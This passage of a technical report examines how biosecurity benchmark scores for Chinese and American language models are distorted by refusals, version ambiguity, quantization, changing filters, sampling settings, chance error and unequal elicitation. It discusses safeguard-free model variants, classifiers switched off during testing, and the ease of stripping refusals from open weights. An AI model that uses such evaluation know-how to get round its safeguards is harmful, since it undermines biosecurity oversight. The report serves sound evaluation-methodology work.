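| Sensitive questions right | 20 of 40 | Refused (would get 24 of 40) |
| Raw score | 68% | 51% |
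| Refusal-corrected score | 68% | 85% |
| Score if it answered everything | 68% | 75% |

The American model is actually 7 points better, but the raw scores put it 17 points behind and the corrected scores put it 17 points ahead. The correction exaggerates its lead because it compares the American model's results on the easier questions with the Chinese model's results on the whole test. If the sensitive questions had been the easier ones, the correction would have made the American model look worse than it is.

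A fairer method is to compare the models only on questions that both answered. Here those are the 60 routine questions, on which the American model scores 85% and the Chinese model 80%. The 5-point lead is real, but the comparison leaves out the sensitive questions, which may matter more for assessing risk.

Missing answers can also lower a Chinese model's score. K3 had missing answers on Moonshot's filtered service, and its raw score there would have been far below GPT-4o's. With the unfiltered weights, K3 scored higher than GPT-4o.

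### What a tester needs to publish

Readers can calculate both scores and the bounds from the total number of questions and the numbers right, wrong and unanswered. They can also use the refusal rate and either score, if the tester says which score it is. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, gives the necessary figures for all 28 of its models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max got 64.7% of all questions right and declined 2.9%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got 63.2% right and declined 6.6%. On the questions they answered, DeepSeek was ahead, with 67.7% to Qwen's 66.7%. A reader who saw only one of these scores would not know that the order depended on whether declined questions were counted.

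Reports of biology tests should count unanswered questions in at least three separate groups: those blocked by a filter, those refused by the model, and those missing for technical reasons, such as a timeout or an answer the grader couldn't read. Sonnet's 65.1% would be much easier to interpret if Agarwal had published these counts for its 516 remaining questions. Reports should also explain how partial answers are treated and how repeated runs are combined. LatchBio, for example, averages the results for each task first, so multiplying its corrected scores by (1 − *r*) only approximates its raw scores. The test date matters too, because a company can add a filter without changing the model's name, as Google did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

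Readers can compare two models on the questions both answered only if the tester publishes each model's outcome on each question, not just totals. A list of question numbers marked right, wrong, blocked or refused is enough, so the tester needn't reveal any sensitive material.

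## Which model was tested, and when

Test results are of little use if readers can't tell which model was tested. "DeepSeek V4 Pro" has referred to two different models in 2026. CAISI's evaluation in April and SecureBio's *BioTIER* run on 10 June both tested a preview version. DeepSeek replaced the preview on 13 August, and Concordia AI assessed the replacement. Agarwal's audit also covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it came out in August, so its date alone doesn't show which version he tested.

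### One name, several systems

The table lists some common names and the systems that each could refer to.

| Name | Systems it could mean | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | V3 (December 2024), V3-0324 (March 2025), V3.1 (August 2025), V3.2 (December 2025) | Open |
| DeepSeek R1 | R1 (January 2025), R1-0528 (May 2025), six smaller distilled models (January 2025) | Open |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Preview (April 2026), 0813 (August 2026) | Preview open; 0813 API only at launch |
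| Kimi K2 | K2 (July 2025), K2-0905 (September 2025), K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Open |
| Kimi K3 | K3 (July 2026) | API first; weights due by 27 July |
| Qwen3 235B | Original (April 2025), Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 (July 2025) | Open |
| Qwen Max | Qwen3.7 Max (by June 2026) | Unclear |
| GLM-5 | GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open |

It can be hard to establish whether a model is open-weight. *BioTIER* counts Qwen3.7 Max as open-weight, but Alibaba offered earlier Max models, such as Qwen2.5-Max, only through its API. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, Willison (2026) could reach the new V4 Pro only through an API. He found no confirmation that DeepSeek would release its weights, though he thought a release was likely.

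Mixing up two versions of a model can cause a large error. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured DeepSeek's R1 at 72.6% on the science test GPQA and its update, R1-0528, at 81.3%. DeepSeek reported similar figures, 71.5% and 81.0%. The difference of about 9 points is larger than the 3.1 points between Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same evaluation. The size of the error depends on the test. R1-0528 gained only 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but more than doubled R1's score on a set of cybersecurity challenges, from 16.7% to 35.5%.

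The distilled models differ even more from R1. DeepSeek made them by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers R1 generated. They have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. A result for "R1 7B" is a result for a modified Qwen model, so it is very weak evidence of how well R1 answers biology questions.

Two versions of a model can also differ when their size and design are the same. DeepSeek made the July 2026 version of V4 Flash by repeating only the post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. It reported that this small model far exceeded the preview of the larger V4 Pro on agent tests. Developers usually train refusals into a model during post-training, so an update like this could change safeguards as well as skills.

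### API names that move to a new model

A tester who uses a developer's API names the model in each request. The developer can later assign that name to a different model, and the tester's software will keep working. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records many such changes.

| API name | Models it reached, with the date of each change |
|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | V3 (26 December 2024), V3-0324 (24 March 2025), V3.1 (21 August), V3.1-Terminus (22 September), V3.2-Exp (29 September), V3.2 (1 December), V4 Flash (24 April 2026) |
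| deepseek-reasoner | R1 (20 January 2025), R1-0528 (28 May), then the same models as deepseek-chat from V3.1 onwards, in thinking mode |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Preview (24 April 2026), 0813 (13 August) |
| deepseek-v4-flash | Preview (24 April 2026), 0731 (31 July), V4.1 Flash (10 September) |
| deepseek-flash | V4.1 Flash (10 September 2026), V4.1-Flash-1017 (17 October) |

From 21 August 2025, deepseek-reasoner no longer pointed to an R1 model. DeepSeek replaced V3.1-Terminus after only a week, so a ten-day test in late September 2025 would have mixed answers from at least two models.

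DeepSeek announced these changes. When it released the new V4 Pro, DeepSeek (2026) told developers that "Model names remain unchanged", and TechNode reported that the API documentation listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 as the current version behind the name. A tester who checked the documentation that day could have recorded the exact version, but someone who later finds only "deepseek-v4-pro" in a paper needs the test date to work it out. The log also seems to contain an error, because its entry for the release of R1 tells developers to use the name deepseek-reasoner to reach DeepSeek-V3 instead of R1.

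A change of model can affect which questions a tester can ask. V4 Flash accepted only text, so a tester could have given it only the 101 text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. Since 10 September, the name deepseek-v4-flash has pointed to V4.1 Flash, which also accepts images, so a tester could give it all 322 questions.

A model's scores can rise quickly while its name stays the same. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of knowledge in many subjects, DeepSeek reported 36.8% for deepseek-flash in September and 42.6% after the October update, 37 days later. DeepSeek also retires names, and it scheduled deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner to stop working on 24 July 2026. Anyone repeating an old test therefore has to find out which version was tested and get its weights.

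### Labels in published studies

The same model label can refer to different weights on different platforms. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) tested how accurately four models answer factual questions about different countries' AI policies. One was DeepSeek-V3-0324, which Hung accessed through Together AI, a host that labelled it "deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3". On Hugging Face, where DeepSeek publishes its weights, that label belongs to the original V3 from December 2024. A reader who saw only the label would probably assume that Hung had tested the older model.

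Hung avoided that mistake by reporting both the label and the version behind it. He did the same for the French company Mistral, whose API name "mistral-large-latest" is meant to refer to a new model with each release. But he wrongly writes that V3-0324 has the same weights as the original V3. DeepSeek had trained the model further, and its GPQA score rose from 59.1% to 68.4%. Hung also sent some of his Qwen3-235B questions to Instruct-2507, which he likewise describes as having the same weights. Alibaba had released Instruct-2507 as an updated model with its own weights, so his single Qwen result combines two models.

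Biosecurity research has similar problems. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and screened the answers with other software. They ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models from downloaded weights and named the files, so others can find the same versions. Their labels for the models they reached through APIs are less precise. "Kimi-k2", for instance, could mean the July 2025 release or the September update. They also list Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 as closed models, although the weights of both are public.

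Quan and colleagues give a date for every model, usually its release date. For ten API models that they considered to have no publicly announced release date, they instead give the day they used the API, 20 March 2026. GPT-5 is one of these, although OpenAI released it in August 2025, so a plot of scores against the listed dates would place it about seven months too late. The access date is more useful than the release date, though, for judging what the researchers tested. They list GPT-4o under its release date of May 2024, but OpenAI later released other versions, including one from November 2024 that SecureBio tested, so the listed date doesn't show which version Quan and colleagues used.

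### Why hosts differ

Even an exact version name doesn't fully describe a hosted model, because hosts can store the weights at different levels of precision. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need about 1,340 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 671 at 8 bits (FP8) and 336 at 4 bits.

The saving comes from rounding. An 8-bit code can represent 256 values, and a 4-bit code only 16. If the available values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Each error is small, but every word of an answer depends on billions of weights, so the errors can change which word comes next when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

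According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot did most of Kimi K3's post-training with the weights already rounded to MXFP4, a 4-bit format. This training adapted K3 to the rounding, and the MXFP4 version is the official model rather than a degraded copy of a better one. A 16-bit model that a host rounds after release may not tolerate the rounding as well.

Software also differs between hosts. A host must put each message into the format used in the model's training, limit the length of answers, and turn the model's output into commands for tools such as a database search. K3's model card also requires the software to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it in multi-turn conversations. If a host omitted that reasoning, K3 might do worse on long tasks even though its weights were intact.

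A host may offer a mode that the developer doesn't. SemiAnalysis reports that, according to the model card, K3 always has thinking on, at one of three levels. Agarwal's 88.9% for K3 came from a third-party host with thinking off, so it may not match any setting that Moonshot recommends.

In *BixBench3*, Koch and colleagues got Kimi K3's answers only from Moonshot. They got GLM-5.2's through OpenRouter, an intermediary that spread the requests over five hosts (Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius, Together and Chutes). K3 scored 0.47 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.46, but GLM-5.2's score is an average over the five hosts.

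OpenRouter's choice of hosts affected cost, because hosts charge less for text they have recently processed and still have in a cache. GLM-5.2's text was in a cache 40.1% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the other models. Koch and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the spread of requests across hosts. This suggests that OpenRouter often changed hosts in the middle of a task, so several copies of GLM-5.2, possibly with different settings, may have worked on the same task.

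An average can also hide a faulty host. Suppose five hosts each answer an equal share of the questions. Four get 60% right, but a software error reduces the other to 20%. The combined score is 52%. Readers would think the model was 8 points worse than it is, and they couldn't tell from the score that one host was faulty.

### Checking a copy against the original

CAISI chose the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 over the 16-bit version because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai also serves FP8 to its users. CAISI reproduced two published scores, one on GPQA-Diamond and one on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. It did this to rule out errors in its setup and to verify that quantization had not made the model much worse.

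The check is good evidence that the setup worked, but weaker evidence about quantization, because Z.ai may also have used FP8 to get its scores. Both sides would then have the same loss, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. If Z.ai used 16-bit weights, the match shows that FP8 reduces accuracy only slightly on these tests. Even then, a loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed, because CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of 2 points. Neither test measures refusals, which quantization could affect differently.

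Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a more systematic comparison of the companies that host Kimi K2. It sends each host the same requests and examines the model's tool calls, which are its commands to run a search or other software. It measures how closely the model's choices of when to call a tool match those it makes on Moonshot's own API, and whether the calls are in the right format.

In the test on 15 November 2025, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster "Turbo" service and 1,703 on Fireworks, all correctly formatted. The 26-call difference between Moonshot's two services gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. On Fireworks, the model made 255 fewer calls than on the standard service, or 13% fewer. In a biology test that requires searching databases, a model that uses its tools less often could score lower even if it knows just as much.

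Moonshot AI has since extended the project with *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied the release of Kimi K2.6. It gives the settings for each test and reference scores that a host should be able to match, such as 98.4% on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs. Outside testers could use these scores to check a host before running biology tests. Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it examines, so it has an interest in finding them worse, but the verifier is public, and hosts or testers can run it themselves. None of the published checks measures refusals, and biology appears in them only as one subject in broader tests such as GPQA-Diamond.

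### Safeguards that change between tests

The filters around a hosted model can change too, and *BioTIER* provides the best evidence of this in biology. Its 542 prompts include 398 that a model should refuse and 144 that are harmless. SecureBio gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models between April and June 2026. On 2 July it retested four of the models with the same prompts and grading. The table shows how often these four refused the 398 dangerous prompts.

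| Model | Date of first test | First test | 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 May | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 May | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 May | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |

SecureBio's summary of the work gives Gemini's increase as almost 30%. The increase was 28 percentage points in 52 days, or more than 60% relative to where Gemini started. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from the API, and in July almost all of them did. The four models' results on the harmless prompts moved by only about 2 points, so Google's new filter didn't make Gemini noticeably worse at answering ordinary biology questions.

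The summary also lists GPT-5.5 Pro among the models that became less strict, but according to the paper, SecureBio retested GPT-5.5 and tested the Pro version only once.

The test date can change which of two models looks safer. GPT-5.5 refused 22 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than Gemini in May, but 21 points fewer in July. The date also affects comparisons with Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4% when SecureBio tested it on 24 June. GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 34 points higher than that in May, but only 19 points higher in July. CAISI tested American models with their public safeguards on, so its figure for GPT-5.5 also reflects the service at the time of the test.

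The other Chinese models mostly refused less than GLM-5.2. Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%, the lowest rate of all 52 models. SecureBio found that the open-weight model with the highest refusal rate, OpenAI's American model GPT-oss 120B, refused only 47.1%.

That was true in mid-2026 but no longer is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives a refusal rate of 64.6% on the same part of *BioTIER* for Beam, an American open-weight model, the second-highest of the 13 models in Reflection's comparison. This doesn't change the Chinese models' results, but it shows that a developer can train fairly strong refusals into weights it releases. People who download the weights can still remove those refusals.

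Chinese services can change in the same way. On 13 November 2026 DeepSeek added an optional safety check for developers using deepseek-flash. The check reviews both the question and the answer and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. Two testers using the same API name on the same day can now get different refusal rates if only one has switched the check on.

Downloaded weights don't change in this way, but a third-party host's version of the model can, because the host can alter its precision, software or filters at any time.

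### Details that identify the tested model

The details a report needs depend on whether the tester ran the weights or used a hosted service.

| Detail | Weights run by the tester | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Full name and revision of the downloaded files | Exact API name, and the dated version listed behind it |
| Precision | Format used, and whether the developer or tester did the rounding | Format the host states, or a note that it states none |
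| Operator | Serving software and hardware | Each host, with its share of the requests |
| Date | Date of download | First and last day of testing |
| Safeguards | Any filter added or refusals removed | Safety options switched on, and any sign of a filter |
| Check | A published score that the tester reproduced | The same, repeated for each host |

The file revision matters because developers sometimes replace a model's files on Hugging Face without changing the model's name. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes most of the details in the middle column, including the source of the weights, the precision, the chip types and the two reproduced scores.

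If a hosted test takes more than a day or two, the tester can repeat a small set of questions at the end. If the answers differ clearly more than they did between repeated runs on the first day, that suggests the model or its filters changed during the test. With an intermediary such as OpenRouter, the tester can also restrict requests to one host, so that all the answers come from the same copy of the model.

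## Sampling settings, reasoning modes and chance error

The same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, because its answers are partly random. The tester's settings determine how random they are, and some settings also raise or lower the average score.

### How a model draws its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model answering a virology question gives option A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. If A is correct, the model will get the question right about six times in ten.

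The temperature setting changes how strongly the most likely token dominates. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, A rises to 69%, while B and C fall to 26% and 5%. At 0, the software always picks A, which is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. With a top-p of 0.8, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches at least 80%, so here it keeps A and B and never picks C.

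Willison notes that models can still vary at a temperature of 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove chance, because this can also change the score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of being right on a true/false test varies evenly from one third to 100% across the questions. At a temperature of 1, it averages 67%. At 0, it gets every question right where its chance was above half, which is 75% of them, so its score rises by 8 points although the model has not changed.

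### Reasoning effort and output limits

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and an effort setting controls how much it writes. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covered models released up to April 2025, found that built-in reasoning typically raised the scores of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that prompting models to think step by step made no substantial difference.

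Effort labels aren't comparable across models. Koch and colleagues ran each model at its maximum effort setting, which was "high" for Gemini models, "extra-high" for GPT-5.5 and "max" for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Even two models set to "max" can write very different amounts of text.

An output limit caps how many tokens a model may write, usually including its reasoning. Suppose a model needs only brief reasoning for 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 of them right. The other 40 need long reasoning, and it would get 22 of those right if it could finish. It scores 70% with a generous limit, but 48% if the limit cuts off every long answer. A tester might then conclude that the model can't do hard questions, when the limit stopped it from finishing them.

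Quan and colleagues set a limit of 2,048 tokens for the open-weight models in their 32-model study, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. QwQ refused no prompts but produced a protein sequence of acceptable length for only 7.1% of them. The limit could have cut off its answers, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 71.9% under the same limit, and Mistral-Small-24B, which isn't a reasoning model, reached only 3.2%. QwQ may just be bad at the task. Counting the answers that reached the limit would help show which explanation is right.

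Time limits can have the same effect. Kimi K3 timed out in an example from a biology test by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. The test allowed four hours and 200 turns per task.

### Which settings the studies document

The table shows the settings that biology studies with Chinese models give when they describe their test runs.

| Study | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning | Output limit |
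|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Temperature 0 where the service allowed it | Not given | 2,048 tokens for open-weight models |
| Weidener and colleagues | Temperature 0.7, five trials | Not given | Not given |
| Agarwal, on Kimi K3 | Provider defaults, values not given | On at Moonshot, off at the third-party host | Not given |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | As Z.ai recommends | Maximum | As Z.ai recommends |
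| Koch and colleagues | Not given | Each model's maximum | No token limit, 24 hours per task |

Agarwal deliberately used the default settings to measure normal use, but a provider can change its defaults, so another tester may be unable to repeat the run. CAISI's report names the settings it took from Z.ai's advice but omits most of the values. Readers can look them up if Z.ai hasn't changed that advice since.

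Prompt wording can also affect scores. For mathematics tests, CAISI used a Z.ai prompt that asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence percentage. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, and CAISI doesn't explain why. The prompt may make the final answer easier for the grader to find, which might make no difference on a multiple-choice biology test. If it makes the model reason more carefully, the effect could carry over to biology. CAISI doesn't report how the prompt affects biology scores or say whether the American models got the same prompt.

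Differences like these are common even on well-known tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how prompts and sampling settings vary across the software that testers use for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Epoch AI once measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on this test, averaged over 16 runs, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to the settings but couldn't identify which one, because testers often don't publish them. Such a large gap seems unusual, since Epoch AI later found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to its measurements.

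### Average, best attempt and majority vote

When a model answers each question several times, the tester has to turn the attempts into one score. In this invented example, a model answers ten questions five times each.

| Questions | Right attempts on each | Average | Best of five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% | Right | Right |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 60% | Right | Right |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 20% | Right | Wrong |
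| 2 | 0 of 5 | 0% | Wrong | Wrong |
| **All 10** | **28 of 50** | **56%** | **80%** | **60%** |

The average estimates what a user gets by asking once. A majority vote takes the answer that more than half of the attempts agree on, which a user could do without knowing the subject. Best of five counts a question as right if any attempt was right, so it reflects real help only if the user can tell which attempt was right. It's especially misleading on multiple-choice tests. On a four-option test such as WMDP, five random guesses would include at least one right answer on 76% of the questions.

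Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging makes a score steadier without changing its expected value, while majority voting also changes the expected value. So a majority-vote score for one model shouldn't appear beside an average for another. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, along with the number of runs and the uncertainty.

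### Chance error from the choice of questions

A test contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of such chance differences. For a model that answers *n* questions once each and gets a share *p* of them right, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

SecureBio measured GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. The standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/322), or about 2.7 percentage points. The usual 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side, so roughly 56% to 66%. OpenAI reported 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra on the same questions, but the test is far too imprecise to justify two decimal places.

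Repeated runs reduce the part of this error caused by randomness in the answers, but not the part caused by the choice of questions. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs, without defining the ±. If 0.3 is the standard error of a ten-run average, single runs typically varied by about 1 point (0.3 × √10). The formula gives a total error of 2.8 points for one run, which leaves about 2.6 points for the choice of questions, because the two parts add as squares. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.7 points probably also comes from the choice of questions.

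The smaller figure is right for a reader who cares only about those 322 questions. Wang compares this to a driving test with a published list of questions, where a learner needs to know only that list. A reader who treats the score as a measure of general virology skill needs the larger figure. Vals AI's error bars show only how much three runs differed, so they also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

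Counting repeated answers to the same question as separate questions makes the standard error look too small. Agarwal's list of runs includes 6,365 answers from Kimi K3 on WMDP biology, exactly five for each of the 1,273 questions, with a score of 89.1%. The standard error is about 0.9 points with 1,273 questions, but would appear to be 0.4 if all 6,365 answers were counted separately. Agarwal's published range for the 88.9% figure, 87.1% to 90.6%, is correctly based on the number of questions.

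CAISI seems to have counted repeated answers to the same mathematics problem as if they were answers to different problems. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on a test of 55 problems, for which the formula gives an error of 2.8 points. CAISI reports 1.4 points, the error for 220 problems, which suggests that it ran the test four times and pooled the answers.

Related questions cause a similar error. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Koch and colleagues graded 138 outputs per model, but these came from only 20 published studies. If a model's scores across those studies have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its average score is about 0.07. In that case, the 0.01 difference between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol is no evidence that either model is better.

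*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical testing methods report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A reported standard error of 2 points would then be 3.3 to 5 points when corrected.

### Whether a gap is larger than chance

When two models' scores have separate standard errors, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. On the general science test FrontierScience, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 74.5 ± 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5 ± 2.9. The gap is 5.0 points, with a standard error of √(3.1² + 2.9²), or about 4.2. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. These results therefore don't establish either that Opus is better at science or that the models are equal. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere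 from 3 points in GLM's favour to 13 in Opus's.

Even the 4.2 may be too small. Both of CAISI's errors match what the formula gives for 200 answers. If those were two answers to each of 100 questions, the error of the gap could be as large as 5.9.

Larger tests can detect smaller gaps. On WMDP biology, Kimi K3's lead of 3.9 points over GPT-4o is almost three times its standard error of 1.3, so chance is unlikely to explain it. K3's lead of 2.2 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro is less certain. These calculations account only for chance, not for a filter, a switched-off reasoning mode or a faulty answer key.

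Comparing two models question by question can measure the gap between them much more precisely than comparing their totals, because strong models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the invented example below, Model A gets 196 of 322 questions right and Model B gets 180, a gap of 5.0 percentage points in both columns.

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 170 | 110 |
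| Only A right | 26 | 86 |
| Only B right | 10 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 56 |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.8 points | 3.9 points |

If the models disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the gap is *g*, the standard error is √((*d* − *g*²)/*n*). A reader with only the two totals would have to use 3.9 points in both cases and couldn't rule out chance. With the individual results, the gap in the first column is nearly three standard errors.

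Averaging several answers per question reduces chance error further. For a test of 164 coding problems, Wang calculated that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when only their total scores are compared. Comparing them question by question and averaging their answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

CAISI has both models' answers on FrontierScience and could do this calculation. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 4.2 points to 3.0, and the 5-point gap would still be less than two standard errors. Someone comparing an outside result for a Chinese model with a US system card usually can't do the calculation, even when both used the same questions, because it requires each model's result on every question.

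### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Identical settings make a test easy to repeat and prevent the tester from favouring one model. But a limit of 2,048 tokens, for example, is plenty for a model that answers at once and may stop a reasoning model before it finishes. Some services also don't let the tester choose the temperature.

The alternative is to find the best settings for each model. Epoch AI does this in its capabilities index, which takes each model's highest score on a test across different reasoning efforts and hosts. This comes closer to what a determined user could get, but choosing the highest of several results also favors lucky runs. If five settings are equally good and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average. A model tested under only one setting won't have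 its score inflated this way. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on one set of questions and measuring the score on another. CAISI already takes this precaution when testing agent hijacking, selecting the strongest attacks on separate data.

CAISI's use of developer-recommended settings for GLM-5.2 is a reasonable compromise for capability tests, because the tester doesn't choose them after seeing the scores and many users will run the model that way. But a developer may have tuned its advice to popular mathematics and coding tests, so the same settings may not be the best for biology. Testers could check by running each model again under one common set of settings, with an output limit high enough for the longest answers. If the same model leads both times by more than chance would explain, its lead doesn't depend on the choice between the two approaches.

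## Unequal effort to draw out what a model can do

Besides choosing sampling settings and output limits, a tester can rewrite the instructions, supply tools, obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or train the model further. An American developer can do all of this with its own model and can help an invited tester do much of it. Outside testers of Chinese models have often done much less. When two published figures come from unequal effort, the model that got more effort tends to look more capable than it should compared with the other.

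### Levels of elicitation

Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, ranges from asking a question once to retraining the model.

| Level | What the tester adds | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Nothing | Any customer | Anyone |
| Tuned prompt | Wording or an answer format that suits the model | Any customer | Anyone |
| Tools and scaffold | Web search, code, and software that lets the model work in steps | Any customer | Anyone |
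| Larger budget | More reasoning, tokens or turns | Any customer who can pay | Anyone who can pay |
| Safeguards removed | A version without filters, trained refusals or both | Needs the developer's help | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Further training | New training on relevant material | Needs the developer's help | Anyone with enough computing power, data and skill |

A tester can combine these levels in any order. SecureBio, for example, has put plain questions to models with their safeguards removed.

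More effort doesn't always raise a score by much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model, scored 67.1% on the general science test GPQA Diamond at low reasoning effort and 80.1% at high effort. Adding tools at high effort raised the score only to 80.9%. Tools helped more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the score rose from 14.9% to 19.0%. In biology, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on World-Class Biology both with and without Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

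### Early access and special variants

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 2 December 2026, shows how much help an invited tester can get. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, 22 days before the public release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days, received updated versions on 6 November and finished its report a week later. OpenAI also suggested ways to draw out the model's maximum capabilities, though SecureBio chose its own methods.

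OpenAI supplied several variants of the same checkpoint. Some had the full safeguards of the public service. In others, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers but left the trained refusals in place. A "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards of either kind.

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the first variant with classifiers off scored about 61%, excluding refused questions. All four variants in SecureBio's chart scored between about 59% and 62%. Removing safeguards therefore made little difference to the score once refusals were excluded, on a test that leaves out overtly hazardous material. An outside tester with access only to the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra might have reported nearly the same figure, provided the model answered enough of the questions.

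The choice of variant mattered far more on an agent test involving DNA order screening. The first variant with classifiers off refused 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also with classifiers off, that refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards also refused every request, while the railfree variant refused none and scored 69.8%. A tester with only the public version would have learned nothing about how well the model can do this task. "Classifiers off" is also an incomplete description of a test, since it covered refusal rates of both 2% and 100%.

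SecureBio had less time with GPT-5.5 in April, when OpenAI gave it one week with the filter off. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking to the pre-release models and compared them with GPT-5.4. Such manual testing can reveal abilities that a fixed set of questions misses, but in that assessment it covered only American models.

For the automated agent tests in ABC-Bench, SecureBio gave every model the same tools and the same scaffold, a simple loop called a ReAct agent in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. In separate protein-design tests, SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least 20 times per task and the other models 10 times. The extra runs shouldn't raise GPT-5.5's average.

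### What testers gave the Chinese models

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 as an ordinary API customer, without early access, private advice or a special variant. One advantage is that Z.ai, which wasn't notified, could not prepare its service for the test. A version without safeguards would probably have changed GLM-5.2's results little, since The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's biology or cyberattack tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 would have gained more from such a version, because its refusals kept SaferAI from finishing the cyberattack test. On tasks that trigger refusals, ordinary customer access can make the American model look less capable than it is.

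CAISI came closest to testing every model with equal effort. In most of its agent tests, it gave all the models the same ReAct agent and token budgets. It also used the settings that Z.ai publicly recommends, which partly substituted for the private advice that an American developer gives an invited tester. CAISI tested the American models with their filters off but left every model's trained refusals in place.

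Even when CAISI puts equal effort into testing each model, its scores are not necessarily comparable with those that developers report. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, tend to be lower than other testers', likely because of differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Comparing CAISI's 75.3% for GLM-5.2 with the score an American developer reports for its own model would therefore probably make GLM-5.2 look weaker than it is.

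Agarwal did much less to draw out Kimi K3's knowledge of biology than SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. K3 scored 88.9% on WMDP when asked plain questions with reasoning switched off, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting. More effort could raise K3's score by at most 11.1 points, but on a harder test such as VCT, the same limited effort could understate a model's skill by much more.

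| Study | Chinese models | American models | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
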